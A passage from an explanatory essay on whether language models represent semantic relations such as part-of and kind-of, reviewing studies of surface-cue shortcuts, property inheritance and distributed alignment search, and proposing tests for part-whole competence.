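Lehmann and colleagues found three surface cues that influenced the comparisons: which name came first, which entity was more popular, and which name was closer to words like "longest" in a set of word vectors. They call the last cue co-occurrence, though it is nearer to what linguists mean by shared contexts. Because famous mountains also tend to be tall, they selected questions so that every combination of cues was equally common. They then measured the effect of each cue as a risk ratio:

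risk ratio = P(correct | cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | cue favours the wrong answer)

A model that was right 70% of the time when the longer river came first and 35% when it came second would have a ratio of 2 for name order. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close to that, and name order was the strongest shortcut in every model. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for the word-vector cue. In the largest models, the ratio was about 1.5 for whether the model's own figures implied the right answer. In the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on the surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did.

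The 32-billion-parameter models tended to follow their figures when the two values were far apart or the figures were accurate, and to rely on the cues otherwise. The smallest models hardly made this distinction.

Lehmann and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning only in the Qwen3 models. It raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and made the comparisons agree with the figures more often, but it didn't remove the inconsistency. In many of the transcripts they read, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then supply numbers to justify it. In some cases, the reasoning reached a limit of 1,024 tokens before the model gave an answer.

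Someone who saw only the comparisons might wrongly conclude that the models lacked information about the rivers' lengths. The same mistake is possible with part-of, but is harder to detect because there is no separate figure to ask for. The study examined only outputs, so it can't show whether the models had an internal state for "longer than" that they failed to use.

### How much a failure counts

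Without the first premise, failures can still be evidence, but their weight depends on the test. Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

odds after a failure = odds before × P(failure | relation represented) / P(failure | relation not represented)

Suppose a model that doesn't represent the part-of relation guesses, and so gets at least one of the two orders wrong on 75% of pairs. Suppose a model that does represent it still fails on 30% of pairs, because of awkward wording and errors in the answer key. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model represents the relation by 30/75, or 0.4. If the task is so awkward that a model with the relation would fail on 70% of pairs, the factor is 0.93 and a failure barely changes the odds. Even a hundred such failures are weak evidence, because they may all have the same cause.

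Testing another relation in the same format is a good way to find out whether a task is too awkward. In the test with dictionary definitions, GPT-5.6 Luna did well on kind-of pairs but scored almost zero on part-whole pairs. Having to answer with one digit can't explain that difference, although the technical terms for parts and wholes might.

### From success to presence

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model represents the relation either. It is weak evidence if a model without the relation would probably have given the same answer. Kang and Choi's document counts were enough to identify many capitals correctly, although they don't contain any relation.

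The result of a multiple-choice test depends on the wrong options as much as the right one. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of an article when the alternatives were about something else. When the alternatives were subtly wrong, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people's accuracy stayed high. A researcher who used only the easy version would have credited GPT-4 with a skill it didn't reliably have.

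*Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (Lenci, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3 was told that a 60-year-old tree had been 180 cm tall and had grown by 20 cm. It correctly answered that the tree was now 200 cm tall, and it gave the same answer about a 60-year-old man called John. The arithmetic is right both times, but 60-year-old men don't grow taller, and a person would have questioned the story. The correct answer about the tree therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 represented anything about how trees grow.

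Lenci also points out that people often understand sentences through surface cues, without working out the full meaning. A model that takes a shortcut on a question could therefore have the relevant knowledge without needing it. He thinks that people, unlike models, can do more when a shortcut isn't enough.

### Partial competence

If neither inference works, a model's mix of right and wrong answers might simply reflect what it has learned. This partial-competence view draws on the philosopher Diego Marconi, who in 1997 divided knowledge of word meaning into two abilities. Inferential competence covers inferences based on meaning and relations such as synonymy and kind-of. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things, such as calling a horse a horse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* entry, a zoologist may know more facts about manatees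 than someone who grew up among them, but be worse at recognising one. Some patients with brain damage appear to lose one ability and keep the other.

A model trained only on text could therefore have inferential competence without referential competence, but Lenci doubted in 2023 that models had even inferential competence. He argued that training on text organises their internal states mainly by association and similarity, while inference requires something more like a theory, in which facts constrain each other. One response he got from GPT-3 was that Cicero did not smoke, because smoking was not common in his lifetime, but that he had written extensively about the dangers of tobacco. Current chatbots rarely make mistakes this crude, so the example is better evidence about GPT-3 than about language models in general.

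Proietti and Lenci are more generous, crediting models with a "quasi-semantic" competence that stops short of some inferences. They accept that a model may encode knowledge it fails to output, so they look beyond wrong answers to the agreement between three methods with different weaknesses: questions, sentence probabilities and the geometry of word vectors. All three gave some evidence of competence, but none showed a general part-of relation whose direction the models reliably respected.

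A defender could add that training makes this outcome likely. Information about the usual parts of vehicles helps a model predict a great deal of text, but the fact that no car is part of its own wheel helps very little, because people seldom write anything that depends on it. Training a model to predict text would then develop the useful portion of the relation and leave the rest incomplete.

Proietti and Lenci suggest another cause, which is that people learn about parts through physical experience, and only some of that experience appears in text. If they are right, models trained on images and video should do better at the part-of relation than text-only models of similar ability. They should not have the same advantage with relations that depend less on physical experience.

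### Kind-of and similarity in one state

The best internal evidence for partial competence concerns the kind-of relation. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied property inheritance, the inference that what is true of dogs is true of corgis. They asked models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" means nothing, a model can't answer from memorised facts about robins.

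A model could get this right by using the kind-of relation or by noticing that robins resemble birds. To separate the two, the researchers paired each of 44 broad categories with members and non-members, choosing half of the non-members for their similarity to the category. For example, a bee is closer to a bird than a penguin is in vectors built from people's odd-one-out judgments about objects. The researchers also measured similarity using vectors for particular word senses.

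The four models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, answered correctly for 79% to 90% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On average they extended the property to category members, even untypical ones, and seldom to non-members. But they were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar, with a correlation as high as 0.68 when similarity was measured with the odd-one-out vectors. Some of that correlation must come from category membership itself, because each category's vector was the average of its members' vectors and so was bound to resemble them.

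Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the internal state responsible, using a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Take one prompt about birds and orchids, where the answer is no, and another about birds and robins, where it is yes.
2. Learn which part of the hidden state to copy from the second prompt into the first so that the answer changes to yes.
3. Test the same part on new prompts and count how often the answer changes, or stays the same, as it should.

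The method worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers. As a control, they had it learn to produce the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" in place of yes and no, which it did less well. The decisive test used only pairs where kind-of and similarity conflict, meaning untypical members and similar non-members:

| Model | Odd-one-out vectors: all pairs | Odd-one-out vectors: conflicting pairs | Word-sense vectors: all pairs | Word-sense vectors: conflicting pairs |
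|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If the copied state had carried only the kind-of relation, the scores should not have fallen. If it had carried only similarity, the models should have got most of the conflicting pairs wrong. The results fell between these outcomes, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the relation and similarity are entangled. How strongly they are entangled depends on the measure, since scores dropped 17 or 18 points with one and only 3 to 5 with the other.

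Every question went from the broader category to the narrower one, so the test did not check whether the model represented which category was broader. An internal state that encoded only "one of these is a kind of the other" could have been enough to pass.

Human competence may not differ in kind from the models', although the word "quasi-semantic" implies that it does. In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people are more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. He suggested that people may be computing similarity rather than consulting a stored hierarchy. If so, a model that mixes the kind-of relation with similarity may be doing roughly what people do. Sloman didn't test things that resemble members of a category but don't belong to it, so nobody can yet say whether people would exclude them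 better than the models did.

### Making "partial" testable

One can object that "partial competence" only redescribes the scores. Any result between chance and perfection is partial, so no result in that range could count against the view. To explain the scores, the view has to predict which pairs a model will get wrong and under what conditions.

One prediction is that the same pairs should fail however a researcher asks about them, because the knowledge is missing. If the knowledge is present but the model uses it unreliably, different wordings should produce different failures. GPT-4 got both orders right for 69% of ConceptNet pairs with questions and 66% with statements. If its failures had fallen on the same pairs as far as possible, it would have passed both versions for 66%. If they had been unrelated, it would have passed both for only 0.69 × 0.66, or about 46%. Proietti and Lenci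 report the two totals but not the overlap, which would be easy to calculate from the same data. (A high overlap could also come from errors in ConceptNet, so someone would have to remove those first.)

An account of how models represent semantic relations should predict where they fail. If models learn the part-whole relation separately for each class, an intervention that works for the parts of vehicles should work for a new vehicle but fail for birds. If they learn one general relation, it should work for both. If they rely on co-occurrence, success should depend on how often the words for the part and the whole appear together, regardless of class.

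A further test is whether reasoning corrects the errors. It should correct many if the model represented the relation but failed to use it, and fewer if part of the relation was missing. This test is harder to interpret, because a model might work out from their sizes alone that cars are not parts of wheels.

### The four tests applied to part-of

Part-of shows how much remains unknown. The table applies the tests based on Harding's and Yetman's criteria to the evidence so far.

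| Test | Result for part-of | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The information is there | Met for the type of relation, weakly for direction | GPT-4 lists parts accurately. Probes on Llama detect parts and wholes above a random baseline but rarely get both orders right. |
| It extends to new words and wordings | Mostly unmet | Part-of directions differ between vehicles, birds, mammals and buildings, and models rarely recognise part-whole pairs from definitions. |
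| The model uses it | Untested | The interventions described here concern other relations. |
| It can be wrong | Untested | Models sometimes reverse part and whole, but nobody has shown that a state with the roles reversed causes this. |

The first two results come from different models and could change with newer ones. The evidence on geometry is also limited. Proietti and Lenci mention an earlier study of 27 concepts in which part-of was the only one that did not correspond to a direction, but the study tested part-of with just 13 pairs from very different subtypes of the relation.

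The method that Rodriguez and colleagues used for the kind-of relation could fill the two gaps. It would need a property that passes from wholes to parts but not from parts to wholes. For example, if a car is made entirely of an invented metal called daxium, its wheels are too, but a steel car can have a daxium wheel. A researcher could look for an internal state that encodes which object is the part and which is the whole, copy it between prompts, and check whether the answer changes for kinds of objects not used to find the state. The researcher could then swap only the two roles in pairs that the model reverses, to test whether the state can be wrong about which object is the part.
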